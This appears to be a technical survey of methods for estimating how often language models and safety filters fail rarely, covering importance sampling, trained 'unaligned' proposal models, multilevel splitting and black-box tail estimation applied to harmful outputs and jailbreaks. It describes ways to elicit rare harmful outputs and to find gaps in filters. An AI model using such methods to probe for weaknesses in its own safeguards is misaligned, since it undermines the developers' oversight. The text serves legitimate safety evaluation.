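A language model gives every possible sentence some probability, however small, but that doesn't help much. Suppose the proposal does produce implied injuries, but only once in every 1,000 failures. The estimate is then unbiased, but in 82 percent of runs the 2,000 draws contain no implied injury, and the researchers report about 1.5 in 100,000 with the same narrow interval. Most of the other runs contain one implied injury, with a weight of 0.15, which raises the estimate to 9 in 100,000. The average over many runs is 3 in 100,000, but a developer usually has only one run.

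Importance sampling is an unbiased alternative to random sampling if the proposal distribution covers every failure and the researchers can calculate the weights. In 2022 Redwood's team thought there was probably no unbiased alternative. This was too pessimistic in theory but reasonable in practice, because the team's best source of failures was its contractors, and nobody can calculate weights for sentences that people make up.

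Unbiasedness is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Naive sampling with 2,000 draws is unbiased too, yet at a failure rate of 3 in 100,000 its estimate is zero 94 percent of the time. The advantage of naive sampling is that observing zero failures still gives a valid upper bound on the failure rate, here 150 in 100,000. Importance sampling gives no such bound unless the weights have a known maximum.

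Researchers can keep every weight at or below 2 by taking half of their draws from the real system. But only those 1,000 draws can reveal failures that the proposal leaves out, and if none of them fails, researchers still cannot rule out a failure rate of 300 in 100,000.

### Rare inputs to small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on a problem where they could check the answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, read a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and give every token in their vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the output, and estimated how often a random input would produce a particular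 token.

The inputs came from eight distributions, including hexadecimal strings, Python code ending in a colon, Spanish words, and capital letters after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Each distribution drew its random tokens independently, so most inputs were nonsense. To get reference values, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. They then chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

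Each method could use roughly 65,536 model calls. A random sample of that size has a 6 percent chance of containing a one-in-a-million output. A program can check which token the model produced, so the measurements required computing time but no human labeling.

One of the two importance-sampling methods is called Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling, or ITGIS. It makes helpful tokens more common at each position of the input, treating the positions separately. If $p_i(v)$ is the original probability of token $v$ at position $i$, the proposal uses

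$$q_i(v) \propto p_i(v)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(v)}{T}\right).$$

The score $s_i(v)$ estimates how much putting $v$ at position $i$ raises the logit of the target token. The temperature $T$ controls how far the proposal moves from the original distribution, and a lower temperature moves it further. The scores depend on which inputs the proposal produces, and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS improves both in turns:

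1. Set all scores to zero, which makes the proposal identical to the original distribution.
2. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal and run the model on them.
3. Calculate the gradient of the target logit for each input. The gradient is a linear approximation of how the logit would change if a different token stood at each position.
4. Average the gradients over the 256 inputs and blend the result with the scores from earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
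5. Calculate the importance-sampling estimate from the same 256 inputs, using the proposal that produced them.
6. Build a new proposal from the new scores and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all 256 rounds. Each round's proposal depends only on earlier rounds, so each estimate is unbiased, and so is their average.

ITGIS has a blind spot because it treats positions separately. If the model gives the target token only when the last two input tokens match, no single token is helpful by itself. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling, or MHIS, scores the whole input instead. Its proposal is

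$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,\exp(M_t(x)/T)}{Z},$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the target token's logit on input $x$, and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs:

1. Start with a random input from the original distribution.
2. Pick one position at random and calculate the gradient of the target logit there.
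3. Draw a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common in the original distribution and that the gradient suggests will raise the logit.
4. Run the model on the changed input. Compare how probable the old and new inputs are under $q$, and how likely the walk was to suggest each from the other. Accept or reject the change at random with a probability based on that comparison.
5. Repeat, and discard the early part of the walk, which still depends on where it started.
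6. Use the remaining inputs as draws from $q$.

The acceptance rule in step 4 ensures that a long enough walk visits inputs in proportion to $q(x)$. Wu and Hilton ran 32 walks at once, discarding the first 1,024 steps of each and keeping the next 2,048. The 65,536 inputs they kept match the budget, but MHIS used 1.5 times the budget if the discarded inputs are included.

The weights are $p(x)/q(x) = Z\exp(-M_t(x)/T)$, which requires $Z$. (The published pseudocode prints this ratio upside down.) MHIS estimates $Z$ from the same inputs, so the final estimate becomes a ratio of two sums:

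$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_j C(x_j)\,\exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-M_t(x_j)/T)}.$$

Here $C(x_j)$ is 1 if input $x_j$ leads to the target token. This ratio is slightly biased even if the draws are perfect, and draws from a finite walk are only approximate. The estimate can also be too high. If a walk found one cluster of inputs that lead to the target and never left it, every $C(x_j)$ would be 1 and so would the estimate. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated $Z$ made little difference in practice and that most of the error came from other steps.

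Both methods beat naive sampling and, on average, the two methods in the study that don't search for failures. ITGIS did better on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model, as one would expect if larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. On the four-layer model, MHIS had an average loss of 1.48, against 1.92 for ITGIS and 2.62 for the best constant guess. A single estimate would have a loss of 1.48 if the true value were nearly four times as high, so even the better method was only roughly accurate.

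The averages don't show the large differences between input distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on prompts of the form "A for American R for Return", where ITGIS was barely better than a constant guess. ITGIS did better on Spanish words. The researchers adjusted all estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them, because many were exactly zero. An importance-sampling estimate is zero when the search finds no input that leads to the target, so it misses any failures that exist.

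MHIS suggests tokens using a method taken from an automated search for jailbreaks. Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling method if researchers can calculate the weights. However, importance sampling can't estimate the rate of a failure that red-teaming can't find.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

The small transformers always gave the same output for the same input, so the only randomness was in which input was drawn. Deployed language models normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal a thousand times and a harmful answer the next. To account for both sources of randomness, an overall failure rate has to be the probability of failure on each prompt, averaged over all the prompts that users send.

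*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell and colleagues, deals with the randomness in a model's output. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to jailbreak them, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. For 74 percent of the requests, the judge classified at least one of the 10,000 sampled answers as harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share of requests rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

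Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge, which was also a language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of requests even if the model being tested never gave a harmful answer.

To estimate the probability of a harmful answer more cheaply, the researchers drew answers from an altered version of the model that is more likely to comply. They then weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would have written it. A language model writes one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token:

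$$w(x) = \prod_{t} \frac{p(x_t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})}{q(x_t \mid \text{prompt and earlier tokens})}.$$

Small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the altered model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5 percent higher than the original does, the weight changes by a factor of about 130. Angell and colleagues limited this effect by blending the two models' probabilities, and by letting the altered model start an answer and the original finish it, so that the probability ratio for every token after the switch is 1. They tried many combinations of settings on a tenth of the requests and picked the one closest to the ideal proposal.

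The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than naive sampling to reach the same accuracy, and the researchers report that it can estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with a larger advantage when the behaviour was rarer.

The check on these results is weakest for the rarest failures. The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers, which contain one failure on average if the rate is 1 in 10,000. An exact 95 percent interval for a single observed failure runs from 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The researchers also left out requests for which the reference value was zero. A request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore enter the comparison only if its sample contained a failure. Its reference value would then be at least ten times too high, and a correct estimate would appear too low.

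Some published estimates are far too low to check with 10,000 samples. The estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for a harmless-looking rewording of it. The researchers confirmed by ordinary sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers. Ordinary sampling can't confirm the estimate of 5 in a trillion, and a proposal that rarely produces the original model's most likely harmful answers would also give a very low estimate.

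The failure rate on one prompt is a poor guide to the rate in deployment. The researchers had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and many changed the estimated probability of failure by several orders of magnitude. They then used the estimates for 30 percent of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70 percent. If a share $G$ of prompts have a failure probability below some level, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts reaches that level is $1 - G^n$. The predictions were accurate, but the researchers split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably ended up in both groups. Predicting the risk of new requests would be harder.

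Even a few false flags from a model judge can also greatly inflate the reweighted estimate. A clean output is about as common under the proposal as under the real system, so its weight is about 1.1. In the example with 2,000 draws, 200 of which are real failures, a single false flag therefore adds about 55 in 100,000 to the estimate, more than 18 times the true rate. However, people can check the few hundred flagged outputs, which would be impractical for the thousands of false flags in a naive sample of 7.4 million.

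### Training a proposal before any failure appears

Angell and colleagues needed examples of the bad behaviour to build and tune their proposal. Collecting some is possible at a rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 100 million. Yang and colleagues developed a method called Iterative Unalignment that needs no examples. It trains a copy of the model to produce the bad behaviour more often and uses that copy as the proposal.

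Training needs a signal that changes before the event happens. The researchers call this a surrogate. If the event is a particular word appearing in the output, the surrogate can be the log-probability that the copy gives that word, averaged over all positions. This average can be computed for every output, including those without the word.

The surrogate doesn't have to match the event exactly, but it matters whether it is too broad or too narrow. Suppose the event is that an AI agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data. A surrogate that rewards every delete command is too broad, and the estimate will be noisier because some draws are wasted on agents that lack the permissions. If the surrogate rewards only one particular delete command, the proposal may almost never produce the others, and the estimate can be too low with no sign of the error.

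If training rewarded only the surrogate, the copy would collapse onto a few easy ways of producing the event, and the estimate would be far too low. Iterative Unalignment therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original model's word probabilities. It adjusts the penalty's strength during training, because a penalty that is too weak doesn't prevent the collapse and one that is too strong keeps the event rare.

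The adjustment depends on how even the weights are, measured by an effective sample size. For $n$ observed failures with weights $w_i$, the relevant ratio is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The ratio equals 1 if all the weights are the same and falls towards $1/n$ if one weight dominates. But it is calculated only from the failures that the proposal has produced. In the example where implied injuries never appeared, the 200 explicit ones had equal weights, so the ratio would be 1 even though the estimate would be half the true rate. Yang and colleagues say that the ratio can't certify that a proposal covers every failure.

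They tested the method on 319 events with two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). Most events were the appearance of a given token within 10, 30 or 50 tokens of output, because measuring the true probability of such an event takes little compute. They generated about a million ordinary outputs and, in each, added up the probability that the model gave to the target token at every position, stopping if the token appeared. The average of these sums estimates the true probability, and every output contributes to it even if the token never appears. For a one-in-a-billion event on Gemma-2, this estimate had a relative error of 1.3 percent.

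On GPT-2 with 50-token outputs, the method needed about 1,100 draws for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, while naive sampling needed 92 million. Even counting training time, the method was about 950 times faster.

These figures use a loose standard of accuracy, requiring only that 95 percent of repeated estimates fall within a factor of ten of the true value. Naive sampling meets this standard when the event has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once, which by the rule of three takes about 3/p samples, where p is the event's probability.

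The advantage is much smaller for events that are only moderately rare, because training costs the same however rare the event is. These are some of the results for GPT-2 with outputs of 10 tokens:

| Event | Probability | Naive draws | Draws after training | Saving in draws | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" in that order | 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 times | 0.017 times |
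| "the", "was", "village" in any order | 8.1 in 100,000 | 37,162 | 640 | 58 times | 0.56 times |
| "a", "the", "king" in that order | 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 388 times | 1.4 times |
| "the", "was", "connect" in that order | 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 times | 35 times |

A saving below 1 in the last column means naive sampling would have taken less computing time. For the most common event, Iterative Unalignment used a twelfth as many draws as naive sampling but about 60 times as much computing time.

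The profanity test is the closest to a real filter. A simple classifier adds up a learned weight for each token in a ten-token output, and the event occurs when it gives a probability of profanity above 0.999. On GPT-2 this happens about 8.6 times in 100,000. Iterative Unalignment needed 64 draws on GPT-2, compared with 34,858 for naive sampling, and 384 on Gemma-2, compared with 47,311. But if training took as long as it did for the single-token events, naive sampling would be faster on both models. On GPT-2 it would take 160 seconds, compared with about 213 for the whole Iterative Unalignment procedure, and on Gemma-2 it would be slightly faster.

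If people supply the labels, labeling cost is a better measure than computing time. Naive sampling was inexpensive in these tests because a program could check every event for almost nothing. If each draw needed a label at 33 cents, the naive profanity test on GPT-2 would cost about $11,500, and the reweighted test would cost about $21 plus a few minutes of computing. Training uses the surrogate, so it needs no labels unless the developers want people to check how common the failures have become.

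The method has been tested only where a good surrogate was easy to write down. Yang and colleagues used a proposal trained to produce the token "connect" to estimate the probabilities of related events. The error grew when the event definition also accepted other tokens in place of "connect", and when it required other tokens in addition to "connect".

### Reweighting for the injury filter

Redwood could in principle have used importance sampling. Its generator assigns a probability to every continuation it writes, so the team could have trained a copy to write about injuries more often and calculated the importance weights. The classifier could have discarded most of the results, so people would have needed to label only the ones it accepted.

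In the random test by Ziegler and colleagues, the final classifier accepted about 37,000 snippets for each miss, so people would have to label about that many to find one. Suppose a copy of the generator wrote about injuries 90 percent of the time, with every kind of injury more common by the same factor. Out of 100,000 snippets, a classifier with the same error rates would accept about 7,550 harmless ones and miss about 74 injurious ones, so people would need only about 100 labels per miss.

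Training a separate proposal for each prompt, as Iterative Unalignment does, would take too long for Redwood's test. On Gemma-2, which is about the size of Redwood's generator, each proposal takes 45 minutes to train on one GPU. A thousand prompts would take a month, and Redwood's test had about 100,000. One proposal would therefore have to serve many prompts, as Angell and colleagues' did, and it would fit some of them worse than others.

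It would also be hard to make every kind of injury more common by the same factor. The easiest way to write more injuries is to write more stabbings and broken bones, and the classifier already catches nearly all of those. The two sentences it is known to have missed in ordinary stories only hinted at harm. A copy of the generator trained to write more injuries might produce such sentences less often than the original, and the estimated failure rate would then be too low.

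## Reaching rare failures in stages

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution that already produces every kind of failure. Splitting starts from ordinary outputs instead. It keeps the ones that come closest to failing, explores the possibilities around them, and repeats this until some of them fail. Kahn and Harris described the idea in a 1951 paper on particle transmission. Ziegler and colleagues hoped to measure failure rates too low for random sampling with a technique like adaptive multilevel splitting, a later version of the idea.

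### The algorithm

The method needs a score $s(x)$ that measures how close an example $x$ is to failure, with $s(x) \ge 0$ meaning that it fails. Between ordinary examples and failures lie levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. An example that reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones, so the failure rate is a product:

$$P(s \ge 0) = P(s \ge L_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

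Each factor can be around 10 percent, which is easy to estimate from a modest sample, even if the product is one in a billion. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a population of $N$ examples, called particles, from the ordinary distribution.
2. Score every particle.
3. Set the level so that the top 10 percent of particles reach it. If that would put the level above 0, set it to 0.
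4. Discard the particles below the level and record the share that survives. If the level is 0, stop and multiply all the recorded shares.
5. Copy survivors at random until there are $N$ particles again.
6. Move each copy by a random walk. Each step proposes a small change and rejects it if the result falls below the level. Otherwise the walk applies the same kind of acceptance rule as MHIS, so that in the long run it visits examples in proportion to their ordinary probability.
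7. Return to step 2.

If failures are impossible, the levels keep moving towards 0 forever, so researchers can stop once the product of the recorded shares falls below a tiny minimum.

### A rate of 3 in 100,000

Suppose the true failure rate is 3 in 100,000 and the population has 1,000 particles. The scores in this example are invented.

| Stage | Level | Particles that reach it | Running estimate |
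|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60 | 100 of 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | −41 | 100 of 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | −24 | 100 of 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | −9 | 100 of 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 300 of 1,000 | 3 in 100,000 |

If each population is as good as a fresh independent sample, the squared relative errors of the five shares add up. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{0.9}{1000\times 0.1}+\frac{0.7}{1000\times 0.3}} \approx 0.196,$$

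or about 20 percent. (The first four shares are 10 percent by construction, so in practice the error comes from setting the levels slightly too high or too low, but its size is about the same.) Naive sampling would need about 870,000 draws for the same precision, enough to find 26 failures.

The five populations contain only 5,000 particles, but every step of every random walk needs a new score. With 20 steps per copy, the four rounds of moves take 80,000 scores, about a tenth of what naive sampling needs. Using 250 steps per copy raises this to a million, more than naive sampling needs.

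Splitting has a much larger advantage when failures are rarer. Measuring a rate of 3 in a billion takes only four more stages, and the relative error rises to 27 percent. Even with 250 steps per copy, splitting needs about 2 million scores in total, while naive sampling needs 4.5 billion draws.

### When the walk gets stuck

The 20 percent figure assumes ideal mixing, meaning the random walk moves the copies far enough for them to count as independent. In the worst case, the copies don't move at all. The second population then contains only 100 distinct examples, the third contains 10, and the fourth is 1,000 copies of a single example. The level can never rise above the best score in the original 1,000 draws, so the run adds no information beyond those draws.

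The copies usually move, but not far enough to become independent. If each population after the first is equivalent to only 200 independent draws, the relative error in the example doubles to about 39 percent, but researchers who calculate it from the number of particles will still report 20 percent.

The estimate suffers more when the population never enters a region that contains failures. Suppose half the failures are injuries in fight scenes and the other half are remarks that imply a death. The remarks all come from one kind of conversation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary outputs and contains a failure 15 percent of the time. These conversations score high enough to survive every early stage, but 90 percent of the time the first 1,000 particles include none of them.

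If the starting population contains none of these conversations, the random walk can't easily find them later. To get from a fight to a conversation by changing one word at a time, it would have to pass through sentences that are neither, and it rejects those because they fall below the level. About nine runs in ten therefore give similar estimates of roughly 1.5 in 100,000, half the true rate. In most of the remaining runs, a single particle starts as one of these conversations and represents a thousandth of all outputs instead of a ten-thousandth, so the estimate is about five times too high. A population of 50,000 would usually contain a few such conversations from the start, but it would require 50 times as much computation.

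### Rare mistakes by image classifiers

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, used splitting to measure how often a small random change to an image makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They allowed each pixel to change by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$ and treated all such changes as equally likely. If $c$ is the correct class and $z_i$ is the classifier's logit for class $i$, the score is

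$$s(x) = \max_{i\neq c} z_i(x) - z_c(x).$$

This measure is the classifier's highest score for any wrong class minus its score for the correct class. It is negative while the classifier is correct and rises smoothly to 0 as the classifier approaches a mistake.

Webb and colleagues first checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 properties that the network could violate. With 10,000 particles and 1,000 steps per copy, splitting found violations of all 172 and of none of the others. Naive sampling missed the eight rarest, even with 10 billion samples. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for naive sampling.

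The image experiments used a network with two hidden layers and ten test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). A splitting estimate took a few minutes, while a naive estimate with 5 billion samples took about twenty. The two agreed closely wherever failures were common enough for naive sampling to find. On MNIST, 250 steps per copy gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many input values and needed more steps. The method also agreed with naive sampling on a network of about 2 million parameters, using a population of only 300.

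They then used splitting to track whether training made failures rarer, which Redwood's random test could not do. They trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and measured its failure rate on 50 images as training went on. The classifier was already mostly robust to changes of up to 0.1 before this training. Failures became rarer for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 the classifier started to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data. The smallest failure rate they tried to distinguish from zero was $e^{-250}$, or about 1 in $10^{109}$.

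### Why a text filter is harder

Webb and colleagues could take their score from the classifier alone because they assumed that a small change to an image never changes the right answer, so a slightly altered 7 is still a 7. In text, changing "sword" to "feather" may remove the injury from a sentence, so a low score from the injury classifier may be correct. A miss therefore requires both a low classifier score and a judge's verdict that the text is harmful.

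If the levels followed the classifier's score alone, the population would move towards peaceful sentences that the classifier is right to accept. If they followed harm alone, it would move towards gore, which the classifier catches. The score has to combine the two, for example by taking whichever condition is further from being met:

$$s(x) = \min\{\,H(x) - h,\ \log t - \log c(x)\,\}.$$

Here $c(x)$ is the classifier's score, $t$ is the filter's threshold, $H(x)$ is a measure of harm and $h$ is the point at which harm counts as a failure. The classifier's part of this is easy to calculate and changes gradually. The judge's part is harder because a yes-or-no verdict has no gradient. A sentence one word away from describing an injury gets the same "no" as a recipe for soup, so the verdicts can't be used to pick out the members of the population that are closer to a failure.

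Text is also discrete. Webb's random walk could change every pixel very slightly, but there is no word 1 percent of the way from "hugged" to "stabbed". Swapping one word may leave the score almost unchanged or move it past several levels at once.

Researchers could avoid relying on a yes-or-no verdict about harm to set the levels by starting from text that is already harmful. Redwood's test set contains 2,447 injurious examples, and 1,000 of them could form the first population. Each level would then require a lower classifier score, and the random walk would reject any step that removed the injury. Redwood's contractors did much the same by hand with the rewriting tool, but they had no acceptance rule to keep their rewrites in proportion to the generator's probabilities.

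A false negative rate of 0.08 percent is the product of three stages at 10 percent and one at 80 percent. With ideal mixing, 1,000 particles would give a relative error of about 17 percent, while random sampling would need about 1.9 million labels to match that. At 20 steps per copy, the walks would need at most 60,000 human verdicts, which would cost about $20,000 at 33 cents each. At the 1,000 steps that Webb and colleagues used, they could need as many as 3 million verdicts, in which case random sampling would be cheaper. The plan is affordable only if a few steps are enough, and text probably needs more steps than images do.

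### A graded score in place of a verdict

A model judge makes more steps practical, and it can also give graded scores. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a judge to score each answer and counts answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. Splitting could use scores below 0.75 as intermediate levels.

This helps only if answers with middling scores are close to harmful ones. A judge might give 0.6 to answers that discuss a dangerous subject vaguely, while the actual failures are specific answers that become harmful when a single detail is added. The population would then gather around the vague answers and might miss the specific ones.

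A graded score can also bias the result even when the sampling works perfectly. Splitting measures how often the judge's score passes the cutoff, so false flags make the measured rate differ from the true rate by the same amount as in a random sample.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, correct for this gap. They use splitting to estimate the probability of a substitute event $A$, such as a high score, and convert it into the probability of a true failure $T$:

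$$P(T) = P(A)\times\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(A\mid T)}.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the precision, the share of substitute events that are real failures, which people can estimate by labelling the final population. The denominator is the recall, the share of real failures that the substitute includes. Estimating recall requires a sample of failures found without using the substitute, and a very good filter has almost no failures to find. Suppose the substitute event has a rate of 6 in 100,000 and a precision of 40 percent. The failure rate is then 3 in 100,000 if the recall is 80 percent, but 12 in 100,000 if the recall is 20 percent. Redwood's random test found only four distinct misses with which to estimate recall.

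Wang and colleagues score each example by how close its internal representation lies to those of known failures. On MNIST, this reduced the average error of splitting by a factor of 400 to 500 compared with the best hand-made scores they tried. For jailbreaks, they used the internal values of Llama Guard, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, and modelled a population of users in which at least 1 in 1,000 was an attacker. Their estimates differed from the reference probabilities by 2.6 percent on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28 percent either way, so the estimates may not be accurate to 2.6 percent. The scoring rule that was best on MNIST did worse on jailbreaks, and a second kind of attack needed a new calibration.

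They also prove a bound that holds even if researchers stop the process early. At 95 percent confidence, the estimate is less than 20 times the true value. The bound does not limit underestimates, such as those from a run that misses half the failures.

### Cutting a text and writing a new ending

A random walk through text must change the text while keeping it readable. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), physicists at the University of Nottingham, do this with a method borrowed from the study of molecules. They cut a completion at a random point and have the model write a new ending, which their algorithm then accepts or rejects.

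Their method also works in stages, but without strict levels. Like MHIS, the walk samples from an exponentially tilted version of the original distribution. Here the distribution is tilted by the quantity of interest, and the tilt gets stronger in ten steps. A formula from physics then combines the samples from all the tilts with some ordinary samples to recover the original probabilities, much as importance weights do.

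Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They scored two quantities, a readability index based on word and sentence length and the log-probability of the whole completion. For each quantity, they gave their method and direct sampling the same budget of roughly 420 million tokens. Their method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling could detect. In the far tails, some estimates changed by nearly 100% when they doubled the number of steps, so those estimates are probably right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

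The method needs access only to the model's completions, not its weights. It also shows what the rare outputs look like. Many of the stories that were hardest to read were long strings of repeated syllables, but the model gave them a high probability.

Cutting and rewriting would also work for the injury filter's generator. The generator writes each new ending with its own probabilities, so researchers using splitting would only have to check that the result was still above the level, with a small correction if the length had changed. In the later stages, though, rewriting from an early cut would usually remove the injury, and a late cut would change only a few words.

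Readability is also a much easier target than injury, because every text has a readability score. Dorman and colleagues say that a property absent from nearly all outputs needs a smoothly varying stand-in.

### Copying half-written answers

Researchers can also apply splitting to incomplete answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many answers to the same prompt and pause them at regular checkpoints. At each checkpoint they sort the partial answers into bins, make extra copies in bins with few answers and remove some from bins with many. The model then continues every copy at random, so the copies become different without a random walk.

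Each partial answer carries a weight that corrects the estimate for resampling. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 stories are peaceful at a checkpoint and 10 are tense. The algorithm resamples them to 500 of each, giving every peaceful story a weight of 0.00198 and every tense one a weight of 0.00002. If 15 of the tense stories and none of the peaceful ones end in a failure, the estimate is 15 × 0.00002, or 3 in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased however the researchers choose the bins, but a poor choice makes it noisier.

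Liu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing bins on a small story model, using a classifier's toxicity score to define the rare event. Each run used 14,336 samples. The gain in the last column is the number of direct samples that one sample from the method replaces.

| How the bins were chosen | Average estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 0.18 |
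| Toxicity score of the partial story | 1.86 | 4.79 | 0.38 |
| Internal values at the last token (layer 3), later the toxicity score | 1.19 | 2.93 | 1.01 |
| Average internal values (layer 4), later the toxicity score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.16 |

The toxicity score alone did worse than direct sampling, because a story that will turn toxic usually looks harmless at the beginning. The model's internal values contain earlier signs of where the story is going, but even the best bins only halved the number of samples needed. They did make the results less erratic. Only 2.9 percent of runs returned zero, whereas direct sampling with the same budget would return zero about 84 percent of the time.

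Direct sampling produced 13 toxic stories in about a million samples, which gives a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, with a 95 percent interval from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. Every method except the random bins gave an average inside that interval, so the averages can't show which of those methods was most accurate. The spread between runs is better evidence.

By the same measure, the importance-sampling method from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* had a gain of about 0.6 here, far below the 10 to 20 that its developers reported. Liu and colleagues ran it on a different model and event, so the results don't conflict, but they show how much the saving depends on the problem.

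The best versions need access to the model's internal values, but binning by the harm score alone requires only the ability to continue a partial answer and score it. That version did better on jailbreak requests to Llama-3.1-8B than on stories, though harmful answers to those requests were far more common, at 0.25 to 3.8 percent in three of the categories.

Weighted samples remain useful if the definition of a failure changes, because they all come from the original model. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity cutoff and reused them for a lower one, where the reference rate was 2.89 in 10,000. One set of weighted samples gave an estimate of 2.85 in 10,000, while reused importance samples gave 1.21 in 10,000. A team that had measured only vividly described injuries could therefore extend the count to implied ones without generating new samples.

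### Measuring models through prompts and responses alone

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues applied splitting to commercial models that they could only send prompts to. They generated each prompt from a list of 200 random numbers, so that the random walk could change the numbers instead of the words directly. A fixed formula turns the numbers into 40 tokens, using the token embeddings of a small open model. Each step of the walk changes the numbers slightly, and the prompt changes whenever one of its positions comes closer to a different token's embedding.

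The researchers scored each response by its length and, for open models, its repetitiveness. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, produced at least 20,000 tokens for an estimated 3.4 in 10,000 prompts. That run used levels of 878, 1,719, 8,118 and 20,000 tokens and took 3,700 queries. Assuming ideal mixing, naive sampling would have needed about 103,000 queries for the same precision, or 28 times as many. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.3 percent from 1,900 queries, and naive sampling would have needed only about 4,800.

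These savings are upper limits because the copies in each stage are not fully independent. Responses of equal length can also make the estimate too low. If many particles tie at a level, more than 10 percent reach it, but the formula still uses 10 percent for that stage. Eshra and colleagues found good agreement between their estimates and direct sampling in four cases, but they make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates.

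The rates also apply only to this artificial source of prompts. Building the prompts from a different model's embeddings changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to ordinary traffic. For a text filter, researchers would also have to replace length, which a program can count, with a graded measure of undetected harm.

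### Splitting inside the model

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid working with discrete text by changing the model's internal values directly. Their method, GA-AMLS, estimates how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token. Each particle is an activation, here the list of 512 numbers the model computes just before its logits. The score is the target token's logit minus the largest other logit, so it reaches 0 when the model is about to choose the target.

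The researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, record the activations and fit a probability distribution to them. They use a Student's t-distribution for each rescaled coordinate because it has heavier tails than a normal distribution. The particles then go through the usual stages. Each step of the random walk adds noise and a small push towards activations more typical of ordinary inputs, and the walk rejects any move that falls below the level. The push keeps the activations realistic while the rising levels drive them towards the target token. Without the push, the loss in tuning was about 2.1 times as high, even though the walk took twice as many steps.

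Parulekar and Liu tested it on Wu and Hilton's transformers, input distributions and range of target probabilities. GA-AMLS mostly avoided the zero estimates that importance sampling often gave for the rarest tokens, and its estimates centred close to the reference values, although they scattered widely from token to token. (Whether it beats the best alternative depends on how heavily the evaluation penalises underestimates.)

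GA-AMLS needs fewer runs of the full model. The reference values took about 4.3 billion runs for each input distribution, while GA-AMLS runs the full model only to record the ordinary activations. Each later step repeats only the final calculation that turns an activation into logits. The method requires many of these steps, which must run in sequence, and access to the model's weights.

The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, and that distribution may be wrong in the tails even if the walk mixes perfectly. For hexadecimal strings, some estimates were far too low, and the researchers traced this to the fitted distribution, not to poor mixing. The walk may also visit activations that no text could produce.

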